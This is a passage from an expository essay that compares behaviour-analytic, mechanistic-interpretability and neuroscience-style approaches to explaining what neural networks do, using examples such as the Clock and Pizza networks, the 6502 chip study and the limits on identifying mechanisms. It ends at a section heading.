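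Lanovaz also thinks behaviour analysts already have suitable methods for studying machines. Machines that run the same algorithm can start from different random values and then have different experiences, so he compares an algorithm to a species and each machine running it to an individual. Behaviour analysts often study one individual at a time, comparing its behaviour under different conditions, so that an average over many individuals doesn't hide what each one does.

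His proposed experiment with a chatbot uses a reversal design, in which the researcher introduces a condition, withdraws it and usually introduces it again. The experimenter repeats a made-up word throughout, keeping a neutral face in phase A and smiling whenever the chatbot responds promptly in phase B. Suppose the chatbot responds 4 times out of 20 in phase A and 15 in phase B, then 5 when the smiling stops and 16 when it resumes. Growing familiarity with the word could explain a single rise, but it would not easily explain two rises and a fall that all coincide with changes in the smiling.

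Lanovaz notes that the experiment works only if the chatbot's designers programmed smiles to act as reinforcers. The effect also has to fade when the smiling stops. If the chatbot kept responding, the experimenter could instead use a multiple-baseline design, starting to smile at different times with different chatbots and checking whether each one's responses increased only after the experimenter began smiling at it. Lanovaz suggests further experiments that vary the delay before the smile or how often a response is followed by one.

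When a language model's weights stay fixed during use, the experimenter can return to the baseline by starting a new conversation, provided the product doesn't carry over notes from the old one.

### A digital organism that obeys an animal law

Lanovaz discusses one completed study at length, J. J. McDowell's *A Computational Model of Selection by Consequences* (2004). McDowell simulated an organism with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, favours the successful ones and introduces random variation. The organism's behaviour consisted of numbers on a screen. McDowell reinforced this behaviour on a random-interval schedule, which makes rewards available after unpredictable waits.

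Experiments with animals had already produced an equation for how often an individual responds at different rates of reinforcement:

B = kR / (R + R₀).

Here B is the response rate, R is the reinforcement rate, k is the highest response rate the individual approaches, and R₀ is the reinforcement rate at which B is half of k. If k is 100 responses a minute and R₀ is 20 rewards an hour, the equation predicts 50 responses a minute at 20 rewards an hour, 75 at 60 rewards an hour and 90 at 180. The curve is a hyperbola that rises steeply at first and then levels off.

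The digital organism's response rates followed this curve closely, and under certain conditions they also resembled patterns from earlier experiments with rats. The same equation relates reinforcement to behaviour in a rat and in a short program, even though their internal workings have almost nothing in common. This is good evidence that researchers can find general laws of behaviour without knowing the mechanism. Lanovaz adds that machines respond more consistently than animals, which makes it easier to test one such law against another.

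However, McDowell designed the program to model how consequences select behaviour. Its success supports that theory of animal learning, but doesn't show that machines built for other purposes follow the same law. The equation also doesn't explain why the program produces a hyperbola. To find out, a researcher would have to examine, and probably change, the rules inside the machine by which the algorithm selects and varies its candidates.

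### Questions that a recording cannot answer

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposes a broader science based on the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about animals, which concern a behaviour's mechanism, development, function and evolution. A researcher studying a system that recommends videos could ask what computation led it to choose a particular video, how training and users' clicks shaped its choices, what those choices achieve for viewers or the company, and which earlier systems it descends from.

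A recording of the system's activations mainly helps researchers study mechanism, and the record of its training helps them study development. To study function and evolution, they need information about users, companies and earlier systems, which they would not find inside the machine.

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) makes the related argument that an agent's behaviour depends on its surroundings and the feedback it receives as well as on the model's internals. Agents here are language models that can use tools, keep a memory and interact with people or other agents. Two agents with identical weights may act differently because only one can search the web, or because a third agent has misled one of them.

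### Overskeid's objection

Overskeid (2018), in *Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior?*, judges behaviourism by its own goals of predicting and controlling behaviour. In an example he takes from Skinner, someone notices a faint haze at the edge of a forest. A person who takes it for fog walks on, while one who takes it for smoke raises the alarm. The haze is the same in both cases, so the interpretation seems to determine what the person does. Overskeid concludes that researchers who look for causes only in the environment may miss the most effective thing to change. Skinner accepted that private events could be causes, though "not initiating causes", but Overskeid finds that nobody has fully explained the difference.

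Behaviourists can reply that the interpretation has a history too. Perhaps the person who raises the alarm has seen a forest fire before. Moore (1984), in *On privacy, causes, and contingencies*, argues that whatever a private event contributes presumably goes back to some earlier public event. Someone who wanted to change the interpretation would also normally have to do something public, such as telling the walker about a fire nearby. Therapists similarly try to change their clients' thoughts by talking to them or arranging new experiences.

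This second part of the reply fails for a machine, because a researcher can keep the input the same and change an internal state directly. A behaviourist could call this change an environmental event, since it comes from outside the machine, but that would concede Overskeid's point that the best thing to change may be inside. The change would also meet the condition Skinner set in 1953, when he called the middle link useless unless someone could manipulate it.

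The argument from history still holds for machines. A researcher who changes an internal state can show what it does, but not why training produced it or what triggers it in ordinary use. Many people also cannot make such changes. Lanovaz imagines a robot in a care home that talks to residents but ignores the staff. If the robot can learn from reinforcement, a behaviour analyst could teach it to acknowledge the staff without changing its code, and an engineer could then copy its trained state to other robots.

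### Whether an activation is a private event

An activation resembles the firing of a neuron, which radical behaviourists class as physiology. It doesn't fit their definition of a private event, because anyone with the right access can observe it and the machine may be unable to report it. Baum would let researchers measure activations but would not accept them as a substitute for the machine's history. *On the “Strength” of Behavior* takes a similar view of electrical recordings from the scalp. Some of these measures reflect what a person has recently been exposed to and are related to how likely the person is to respond. The paper describes them as interesting in their own right, but treats the behavioural findings as complete without them.

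In a late paper that Overskeid quotes, Skinner says that every behavioural account has two gaps, one between a stimulus and the response, and the other between a consequence and the resulting change in behaviour. He thought that only brain science could fill them. In a neural network, activations fill the first gap and changes to the weights during training fill the second. So even on Skinner's view, a behavioural account of a network is incomplete without its internals, although they do not replace an account of its history.

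Some of what a language model does before it answers, such as writing out its reasoning, is closer to Moore's covert behaviour. This reasoning can affect the answer much as silent thinking can affect what a person says. Users may not see the written reasoning, but it is private only in the way that singing alone in a room, Baum's example, is private, so Baum has no reason to exclude it.

A subtotal inside the network is harder to classify. Suppose a model adds three numbers without writing any reasoning, and one of its activations carries the sum of the first two. The model never produces this subtotal as a token, but it affects the next step much as a silent subtotal does in a person's mental arithmetic, and Marr counts the person's subtotal as behaviour. Lanovaz would leave the network's subtotal to the engineers. A behaviour analyst who did so could still predict the answer from the three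 numbers and the model's past performance. But if the total were wrong, the answer alone would not show whether the model had added the first two numbers incorrectly or made its mistake afterwards.

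## The view that behaviour is best explained from inside the machine

When a network adds three numbers in two steps, a researcher who can read and change the subtotal can find out which step went wrong. Researchers who favour explanations from inside the machine think much of machine behaviour can be explained this way. They argue mainly that two networks can give the same answers by different computations, and that the difference may show only on unfamiliar inputs.

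Researchers who hold this view call their field mechanistic interpretability. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes Chris Olah as one of the first to try systematically to open the black box and "understand all its pieces". In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah explained the aim by comparing neural networks with ordinary software. A programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary file that a computer can run but people can hardly read. Training turns a goal directly into weights, so a neural network never has source code. Olah wants to work backwards from the weights to something like source code.

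Olah compares a network's weights to a program's binary file, its activations to the program's state as it runs, and its features to variables. He admits that he has no fully satisfactory definition of a feature, but his examples are properties of an input that a network represents, such as a curve or a car. In one image-recognition network, neurons that detect windows excite a car-detecting neuron if the windows are near the top, and neurons that detect wheels excite it if the wheels are near the bottom. A researcher who knows what those earlier neurons detect can read the weights as a rough definition of a car. A circuit is a small set of connected components that carries out a computation like this.

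### Olah's comparison with neuroscience

Olah had earlier listed six reasons why his job was easier than a neuroscientist's, in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He mostly had image-recognition networks in mind, and some of the advantages are weaker for today's large language models.

He first notes that a researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs and record more later. This is still true for anyone who has a language model's weights, but storage has become a constraint. The main activations of the smallest Llama 3 model take up about 2.2 gigabytes for a page and a half of text, so a million such texts would need 2.2 petabytes. In practice, researchers choose which activations to keep.

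Olah could also look up the strength and sign of every connection, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. He thought a patient researcher could "literally read algorithms directly off the weights". Language models' weights are harder to read this way because, as Olah explained in his talk, the residual stream lets a neuron affect components many layers later without a direct connection to them.

Olah's next advantage, having few distinct neurons to study, has mostly disappeared with language models. Image-recognition networks often use copies of one detector at every position in the picture, and a researcher only has to study one copy. Olah estimated that the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, had about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain, and he and his colleagues could look at all of them. Language models also reuse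 their weights at every token position, but the smallest Llama 3 model still has 458,752 distinct MLP neurons (32 layers of 14,336), far too many to study one by one.

Olah also valued being able to design an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The researcher starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activation. The resulting image suggests what the neuron responds to, such as a whole dog's head or only an eye. This works less well for language models because text is made of separate tokens, which can't be adjusted in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers often search existing text for passages that activate the neuron instead, and then have to work out which part of each passage activated it.

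Experimenters can switch off or alter any neuron. Olah mentions a game-playing network that stopped responding to one kind of enemy but kept its other skills, and a group that rewrote a large part of an image network by hand and put that part back. Anyone with a language model's weights can still make such changes.

Different laboratories can study the same network. Olah and his colleagues all knew that neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detected cars, and they could start from it when exploring its neighbours. Outsiders can build shared knowledge of an open-weight language model in the same way, but not of a commercial model whose developer keeps the weights private.

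Another advantage is that Olah does not have to weigh an experiment's results against an animal's suffering. But he thought people should consider whether networks might eventually deserve moral concern, and Amodei suspects that the question of rights for AI systems will become important.

### Two ways to add on a clock

These advantages make it possible to look for a mechanism. Barez and colleagues give a behaviour analyst a reason to do so even when the inputs and outputs are already known, which is that two models with the same behaviour may work in very different ways. One may use a method that generalises, while the other uses a shortcut that does not, like the program that looks up products in a stored table.

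Researchers have closely examined the mechanism in a simple case, addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 is 4. One way to get this answer is to turn each number into an angle, at 30 degrees an hour. Nine becomes 270 degrees and seven becomes 210, which add up to 480. Subtracting a full turn leaves 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on the same kind of sum with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks learned to place the numbers around a circle, and some appeared to add the angles as above. A network does not store an angle directly. It stores a point's two coordinates, the cosine and sine, and can find the coordinates of the sum from formulas such as

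cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

For 270 and 210 degrees this gives −0.5, which is the cosine of 120 degrees. The network has to multiply values from the two inputs, which its attention mechanism can do. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm.

They also trained networks with the attention fixed, so it could not adapt to the input. These networks learned another method, which the researchers called the Pizza algorithm. It starts with the point halfway between the two numbers. For 9 and 7, this point is towards 8 o'clock, at 240 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 480 degrees, which is the same direction as 120 degrees, so the answer is again 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 is in the opposite direction, at 60 degrees, but doubling this also gives 120 degrees. All the pairs that add up to 4 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, and the network has to identify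 that line, which is like identifying a pair of opposite pizza slices.

The network can double the angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t and an MLP can easily compute absolute values. At both 60 and 240 degrees, the approximation gives about −0.37, while cos 2t is exactly −0.5.

The Pizza algorithm fails on a single circle when two numbers are directly opposite each other, such as 11 and 5, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. In Zhong and colleagues' formulas, the score for the correct answer is always 1 under the Clock algorithm, but |cos((x − y)/2)| under the Pizza algorithm. The sums 9 + 7, 10 + 6 and 11 + 5 all equal 4, but their Pizza scores are 0.87, 0.5 and 0. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle is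 closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measurements. They first calculated how an output score would change if each input's position on the circle moved slightly. The Pizza algorithm adds the positions, so moving either has the same effect. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of moving one depends on where the other is. On a scale where 100 per cent means identical effects, their example Pizza network scored 99.37 per cent and their Clock network scored 33.36 per cent.

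They also measured how much the score for the correct answer depended on the distance between the two numbers. The result is close to 0 if distance explains nearly all the variation and close to 1 if it explains almost none. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. This second measurement uses only the output scores, so a researcher could have made it without access to the activations. Someone who saw only the final answers could not have told the networks apart, because both were always right.

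The researchers then removed everything from the Pizza network's number representations except one circle, and its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles it was 91.4 per cent, while the Clock network cut down to the same size still got every sum right. The two networks therefore differed when damaged, but when intact they both got all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums right. The same behaviour can thus come from different computations, but there were no unfamiliar inputs left on which the networks could have disagreed.

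Two later papers question whether the computations differ. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, downloaded Zhong and colleagues' own Clock and Pizza networks. They grouped neurons that responded at the same frequency around the circle, rather than studying each neuron separately. In both networks, the group they examined formed the flat disc expected of the Pizza algorithm, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation. They concluded that networks could in theory use the Clock algorithm but do not naturally learn it. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the older measurements did not always separate the two designs, though the gradient measurement still showed a large difference between them on average.

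*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks as using an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after dividing a number from 0 to 11 by 3 and by 4 determine the number. If the remainders are 1 and 0, the number must be 4. In the trained networks, each group of neurons similarly raises the scores of a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the correct answer is the one the sets have in common.

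These researchers had the same networks and could compute every activation. They disagree partly about how detailed a description should be when deciding whether two methods are different. Predicting which sums will fail when a circle is removed requires the more detailed description.

### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

A better test of the main argument is whether knowing the mechanism helps predict what a model will do when conditions change. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, aiming to predict whether each of its answers would be right.

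The researchers used five tasks. In one, the model had to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Anna gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. In another, called PriceTag, it had to judge whether an item's price lay between two limits. The other three tested whether it knew facts (RAVEL), could answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) and could follow an instruction (UnlearnHP). For each task, the researchers made two changes that should not affect the right answer, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The model made more mistakes after every change.

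Huang and colleagues' most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts with a simple account of how the model does the task. For the names task, earlier researchers had proposed and tested the account that the model works out whether the first or second name is correct and then writes it. Huang and colleagues found the activations that carried the position, "first" or "second", by searching for values that changed the answer as expected when copied from one run to another.

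To assess a new sentence, the researchers copied its position activations into the model's runs on sentences with other names. If the activations stood for "second", the model should write the second name in each of those sentences. The more reliably it did so, the more likely they judged its answer for the new sentence to be correct.

The researchers compared this with the model's confidence, taken from its output probabilities, and with read-outs trained to predict correctness from activations chosen without regard to the mechanism. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows one changed condition for each task and the best result where the researchers tried several versions of a method.

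| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Read-out at the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, in another language | 98% to 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| PriceTag, with another currency | 96% to 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| RAVEL, with other worked examples in the prompt | 90% to 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, with distracting text | 65% to 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
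| UnlearnHP, reworded | 97% to 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed conditions and raised the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Its advantage was much smaller on familiar inputs, where the read-out at the last token did better on PriceTag (0.955 to 0.907) and confidence did better on MMLU (0.810 to 0.785). Many activations predicted correct answers under the original conditions, but few still did after a change, and most of those affected the answer.

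This is good evidence for looking inside the model, because the researchers did not train any of the methods on answers from the changed conditions. A behaviour analyst could test the model with lira prices and find that it is right 91 per cent of the time, but that figure would not show which answers to distrust. The result is limited, though, because the method predicts only whether an answer is right, not what a wrong answer will be. Its best results were also on the names task, where the mechanism was already well understood. Huang and colleagues suggest that it did less well on MMLU because questions about law and algebra have little in common except the multiple-choice format.

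### From complete explanations to partial ones

Critics object that researchers have full explanations mainly for small networks doing simple tasks, such as adding two numbers, whereas a language model has to do far more. Even some of these small networks have not been fully explained. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers and found that only 34 per cent of them placed the numbers on circles. They left a detailed analysis of the rest to future work.

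Olah replies that the task can be hard without being impossible. He expects reverse-engineering any interesting network to be harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, with no prior knowledge of it. He proposes understanding small parts thoroughly and expanding from there. He and his colleagues tested their account of curve detectors in image networks by writing replacements from scratch.

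His example from language models is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier passage like the current one and copies what came next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and the text reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely. This explains one part of how a model continues a text, and researchers can use this explanation without understanding the rest.

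Olah also acknowledged that superposition could stop the programme. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. In one artificial example, a network fitted five features into two dimensions, which worked because the features rarely occurred together. Olah warned that unless researchers can untangle superposition, a network they think they understand could still behave in unexpected ways. He also said superposition was more common in transformers than in image networks.

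Progress since then has been substantial but uneven. In their survey, Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers could automatically extract features from models with billions of weights, and now have programs that propose circuits and describe features in words. But they also criticise researchers for often accepting an explanation because it seems plausible, without testing it rigorously. They say the common assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested.

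Results on harder tasks are still modest. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) announced a competition to judge from a model's internals whether it has solved an olympiad mathematics problem by a reliable method. The organisers can check this by changing the numbers in a problem, such as the sides of a triangle, and seeing whether the model still gets it right. On a sample with an 8-billion-weight model, a read-out from the last input token was correct 58 per cent of the time and a method based on signs of confidence during the model's written reasoning 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The organisers provided these methods only as starting points for entrants to improve on.

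Despite such difficulties, some researchers still want a complete causal account of a model's computation. Others, whom Barez and colleagues call pragmatic, look for knowledge that helps with a particular job, such as monitoring a model or removing a concept from it. For them, it may be enough to know that certain activations carry a certain piece of information and that changing them changes the answer predictably. Huang and colleagues make a similar claim for their method, arguing that even a partial account can improve predictions. They used what they knew about how the model chooses between options A, B, C and D without needing to know how it reasons about law or algebra.

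## The view that complete records do not amount to an explanation

A researcher who has recorded everything inside a machine still has to turn the recording into an explanation. Some neuroscientists doubt that their field's methods can do this, however good the data. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried those methods on a chip that engineers already understood, so they could compare the results with how the chip actually works.

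### A microprocessor with every transistor recorded

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's packaging, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors. The team then wrote a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours. The simulator gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

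Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The part that adds is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether any of neuroscience's standard analyses would produce this account.

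| Analysis | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Groups that store a state, invert a signal or control the registers | How these groups work together to compute |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one of the three games needed | The transistors do general jobs, and none is specialised for a game |
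| Relating each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors with a strong preference for certain brightnesses | The examples had no direct connection to the pixel's brightness |
| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, but strong coordination across the group | What the coordination achieves |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that differ by region, like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
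| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | The registers' influence on the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall |
| Summarising all the transistors in six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip processes information |

The second analysis copies the study of brain lesions. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. This stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200 and a single game for 186. A transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong is not necessarily specific to that game, because a transistor in an adder matters to any program that needs that part of the adder. The result therefore depends heavily on which games the researchers chose.

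Jonas and Kording matched the six patterns to the chip's signals by comparing them with 25 signals they already knew about. Two of the matched signals are essential to the chip, which makes the patterns look more impressive, but someone who didn't know how the chip worked could not have labelled them. Jonas and Kording also chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results.

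Jonas and Kording concluded that unlimited data would not be enough to understand a brain. They blamed the methods, writing that neuroscientists studying the chip "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking". They thought they would have done better if they had controlled the exact code the chip was running, or if they had had a theory that led them to look for adders.

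"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used only video games because neuroscientists cannot make a brain perform one isolated operation. A researcher with full access to a machine can do something very similar, so control over the code is a good answer to the study. If a program that only adds also failed without a transistor thought to be specific to Donkey Kong, the researcher would know that the label was wrong.

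Lindsay (2022) generalises this reply in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. An analysis should produce a hypothesis that researchers then test with a new experiment. If the prediction fails, the analysis has given them only a story. Lindsay considers trained networks a fairer test of neuroscience's tools than a chip, because their units add up weighted inputs roughly as neurons do. Researchers also don't know in advance how a trained network works, so they cannot steer an analysis towards the answer they expect.

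Work on artificial networks has also confirmed some of the doubts. Neuroscientists have long studied how selectively single neurons respond, but Lindsay describes network studies in which this selectivity mattered much less to performance than the literature had suggested. Strong selectivity sometimes accompanied worse performance. Researchers who have recorded a whole network cannot attribute a puzzling result to an unrecorded region, as those who study a brain can, but Lindsay accepts that they may still struggle to find a satisfying mechanism.

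### Networks too complicated to summarise

Better methods will not help if there is no short explanation to find. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asked what it would mean to understand a network when researchers know its connections, activity, learning rule and entire training history. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, answered that the part we can understand, at least for now, is the code that trains it. Fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn what those lines do. Training then produces millions of weights, and nobody can use them to explain how the network tells a cat from a dog.

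Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference by how far each task can be compressed. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. The board game Go has no known equivalent. They suggest that a reasonable game might have 800 moves with 100 possibilities each, which gives

100^800 = 10^1600 games.

A rule that excluded half of these games would still leave 5 × 10^1599. A player would need more than 5,300 such rules to narrow them down to one.

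On this view, knowledge of much of the world, like skill at Go, cannot be reduced to a few general principles. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, and no general principle implies either fact. People can recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and know many such things about each. A network that performs as well as people must store comparable information, so any short description of it has to leave most of that out. Computer scientists found it hard to shrink networks that classify everyday photographs below about 100,000 weights, and nobody could interpret even the smaller versions.

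Physicists can describe a gas with a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, without tracking its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be described this way, because each neuron may be unique and carry effects from as far back as the animal's birth, whereas gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose the effects of past events. Lillicrap and Kording would rather study the learning rule, the architecture and the training objective. Behaviour analysts would agree that the origins of behaviour are easier to explain than the internal workings, though they look for those origins mainly in the environment.

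Lindsay replies that researchers can reasonably expect to find some description shorter than a full list of weights and activations, though it may not be satisfying. There is some evidence that networks become more compact by themselves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network appears for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts to answer new ones correctly. The network's complexity, measured for example by the length of its shortest description, usually falls when this happens. This shows that training can lead to compact solutions, but the standard examples are tasks with a simple rule, such as addition on a clock face, and there is no similar rule from which a network could work out what clowns carry.

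A stronger reply is that explaining one behaviour doesn't require a summary of the whole network. Lillicrap and Kording say a useful description would let programmers write a powerful network directly, without training it, which is a very high standard. Huang and colleagues' simple account of the names task omits nearly everything the model has learned, but it still helped them predict when the model would answer wrongly. Lillicrap and Kording allow for simplified accounts like this, and accept that people may one day understand an image-recognition network. They expect this to be much easier than understanding a brain, because researchers have all the information and can run any experiment.

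### From a finding to a mechanism

Even a modest explanation of one behaviour can go beyond the evidence for it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares research on networks with the history of neuroscience and finds the same gaps in both. For example, an intervention may show that a component matters without showing what it does.

Experiments on zebra finches illustrate this problem. When researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region, the bird's singing suffers at once. If they permanently destroy the same region, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. Sudden silencing also disturbs the regions that receive signals from it, so the first experiment alone would exaggerate the region's role. Neural networks can also compensate for damage when researchers disable some attention heads, as later components partly make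 up for the loss, to an extent that depends on the input.

To find out what a component does, researchers need experiments whose results depend on which explanation is correct. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice that have to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons in both halves of the brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might maintain this activity alone, or the two might depend on each other. Researchers briefly silenced one half, and its activity pattern quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. The two results together, but neither alone, suggest that either half can maintain this activity and restore it in the other.

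Sometimes several explanations pass the same test. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, cite a warning by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that mechanistic explanations can be non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence does not single out one of them. For example, two different circuits may both appear to account for a behaviour. In one version of a small network that He, Wu and colleagues studied, three different sets of units each carried the relevant information well enough to pass a 90 per cent test, with scores of 94.0, 93.2 and 90.2 per cent. On another task, however, they tested all 10,296 pairs of attention heads in each of five small GPT-2 models, and exactly one pair passed in each model.

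He and colleagues also cite a warning from Sutter and colleagues (2025) that causal abstraction, a common standard for deciding whether a network implements an algorithm, can be too permissive. Under this standard, a researcher matches the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then checks that changing one has the same effect as changing the other. If there is no limit on how complicated the matching can be, the researcher can make almost any algorithm fit.

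If a network has stored 3 and 4 but has not multiplied them, a flexible enough read-out could do the multiplication itself and output 12, as if the network had computed the product. Researchers can guard against this by allowing only simple read-outs, but they must then assume that the network stores its information in a simple form.

Hu and colleagues suggest that researchers treat the level of description as a hypothesis too. Methods for breaking activations into features do not give a unique set, and repeating the procedure can change the individual features. In some studies, however, the algorithm researchers found stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. A description of the algorithm may therefore apply more widely than a list of the components that carry it out.

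### Two networks with the same inputs and outputs

He and colleagues asked which claims about a network's mechanism a limited number of experiments can establish. They proved that a behavioural test can be completely uninformative about how a network is organised, which supports the case for looking inside. Their results also limit that case, because a partial internal recording can be just as uninformative, and some true claims would take an impractical number of interventions to confirm.

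The clearest example is a pair of small networks whose units are either on or off. The first has four units. Each reads the other three and should switch on if an odd number of them are on, but the units are noisy and get this right only 78, 80, 83 and 85 per cent of the time. The second is a chain in which each unit after the first copies the one before it, correctly 69.7 per cent of the time. The experimenter sets unit 1, waits for two updates, then reads unit 1 as the output in the first network and unit 3 in the chain.

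In the first network, the input reaches the output by three routes. Two of these cancel out, because adding two to a count never changes whether it is odd, and the other units' starting states cancel for the same reason. Only a noisy copy of the input is left. To see how noisy, we can rescale each unit's accuracy *p* to 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect unit and 0 for one that guesses. Multiplying the four values gives

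0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155.

The output therefore matches the input with a probability of (1 + 0.155)/2, or 57.8 per cent. In the chain, the input passes through two noisy copies, and 0.394 × 0.394 is also 0.155. The probability of a match is the same, so no number of these trials can distinguish the networks.

Their organisation still differs. He and colleagues measured it by integrated information, or φ, which is roughly how much influence a system loses over its own past and future states when it is cut into parts in the least damaging way. φ is 0.28 bits for the first network and zero for the chain. One contested theory identifies φ with consciousness, but He and colleagues used it because it is hard to measure and behaviour does not determine it.

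These two networks' outputs match only after two updates. Their corresponding outputs differ after one or three, so a more varied behavioural test would tell the networks apart. But He and colleagues also prove that, for any such network with feedback and any chosen delay, a larger network without feedback has the same inputs and outputs and a φ of zero.

If the experimenter also records one suitable interior unit, the evidence should reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Recording all four units should reduce that to about four trials. These figures assume that the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

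### What an unrecorded unit hides

Suppose the experimenter records only three of the first network's four units, one update after setting their states. The fourth unit's reliability does not affect this recording. He and colleagues found that networks with φ as low as zero and as high as 1.13 bits could produce exactly the same data. However many trials were run, any valid 95 per cent interval for φ would have to be at least 1.02 bits wide on average. The largest possible value for a four-unit network is 1.21 bits.

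Waiting for a second update helps because the hidden fourth unit has by then affected the other three. In 256 simulated comparisons of networks that differed only in that unit, recording the other three after one update never showed which network had the higher φ. Recording them after two updates always did, provided the experimenter had a large enough budget.

With two hidden units, even longer recordings may not be enough to determine each unit's accuracy. In a five-unit network of the same kind, the recording depends only on the product of the hidden units' rescaled accuracies. Values of 0.8 and 0.4 give the same product as 0.64 and 0.5, so the experimenter cannot distinguish the two cases from a recording of any length. Setting one hidden unit to a chosen state, just once, can tell them apart.

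A researcher with full access to a network can record every unit, so unrecorded units are mainly a problem for neuroscientists and for outsiders with partial access. But a language model can receive far too many different inputs for anyone to test them all, so even someone with every weight has to judge most claims about its mechanism from a sample of interventions.

### The price of a claim

How large the sample must be depends on α, the acceptable chance of asserting a false claim, and on a quantity that He and colleagues call D*. To find D*, they take the closest mechanism that would make the claim false and work out how much information an average trial gives for telling it apart from the real one, using the best mix of experiments. If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, the average number needed is at least

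log(1/α) / D*.

The logarithm is natural, so information is measured in nats. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3.0, so a claim with D* = 0.1 nats per trial needs at least 30 interventions on average. Reducing α to 0.01 raises the minimum to 46.

Establishing a claim takes much more work when the claim is only just true. To measure the size of a circuit, He and colleagues replaced the activations of a few components with those from another input, and counted the replacement as a success if the network then gave the other input's answer. They called a set of components sufficient if replacing their activations succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how much work it took to establish that one small network had a sufficient set of no more than three units.

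| Best set's true success rate | Minimum average number of interventions | Median number their method used |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 5,230 | 22,500 |

Halving the distance from the threshold roughly quadruples the amount of testing needed. Researchers who test each candidate on a batch of prompts and report the best score can easily go wrong. In simulations with GPT-2 models, this practice led to accepting claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent with 2,000.

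### Equal accuracy, different circuits

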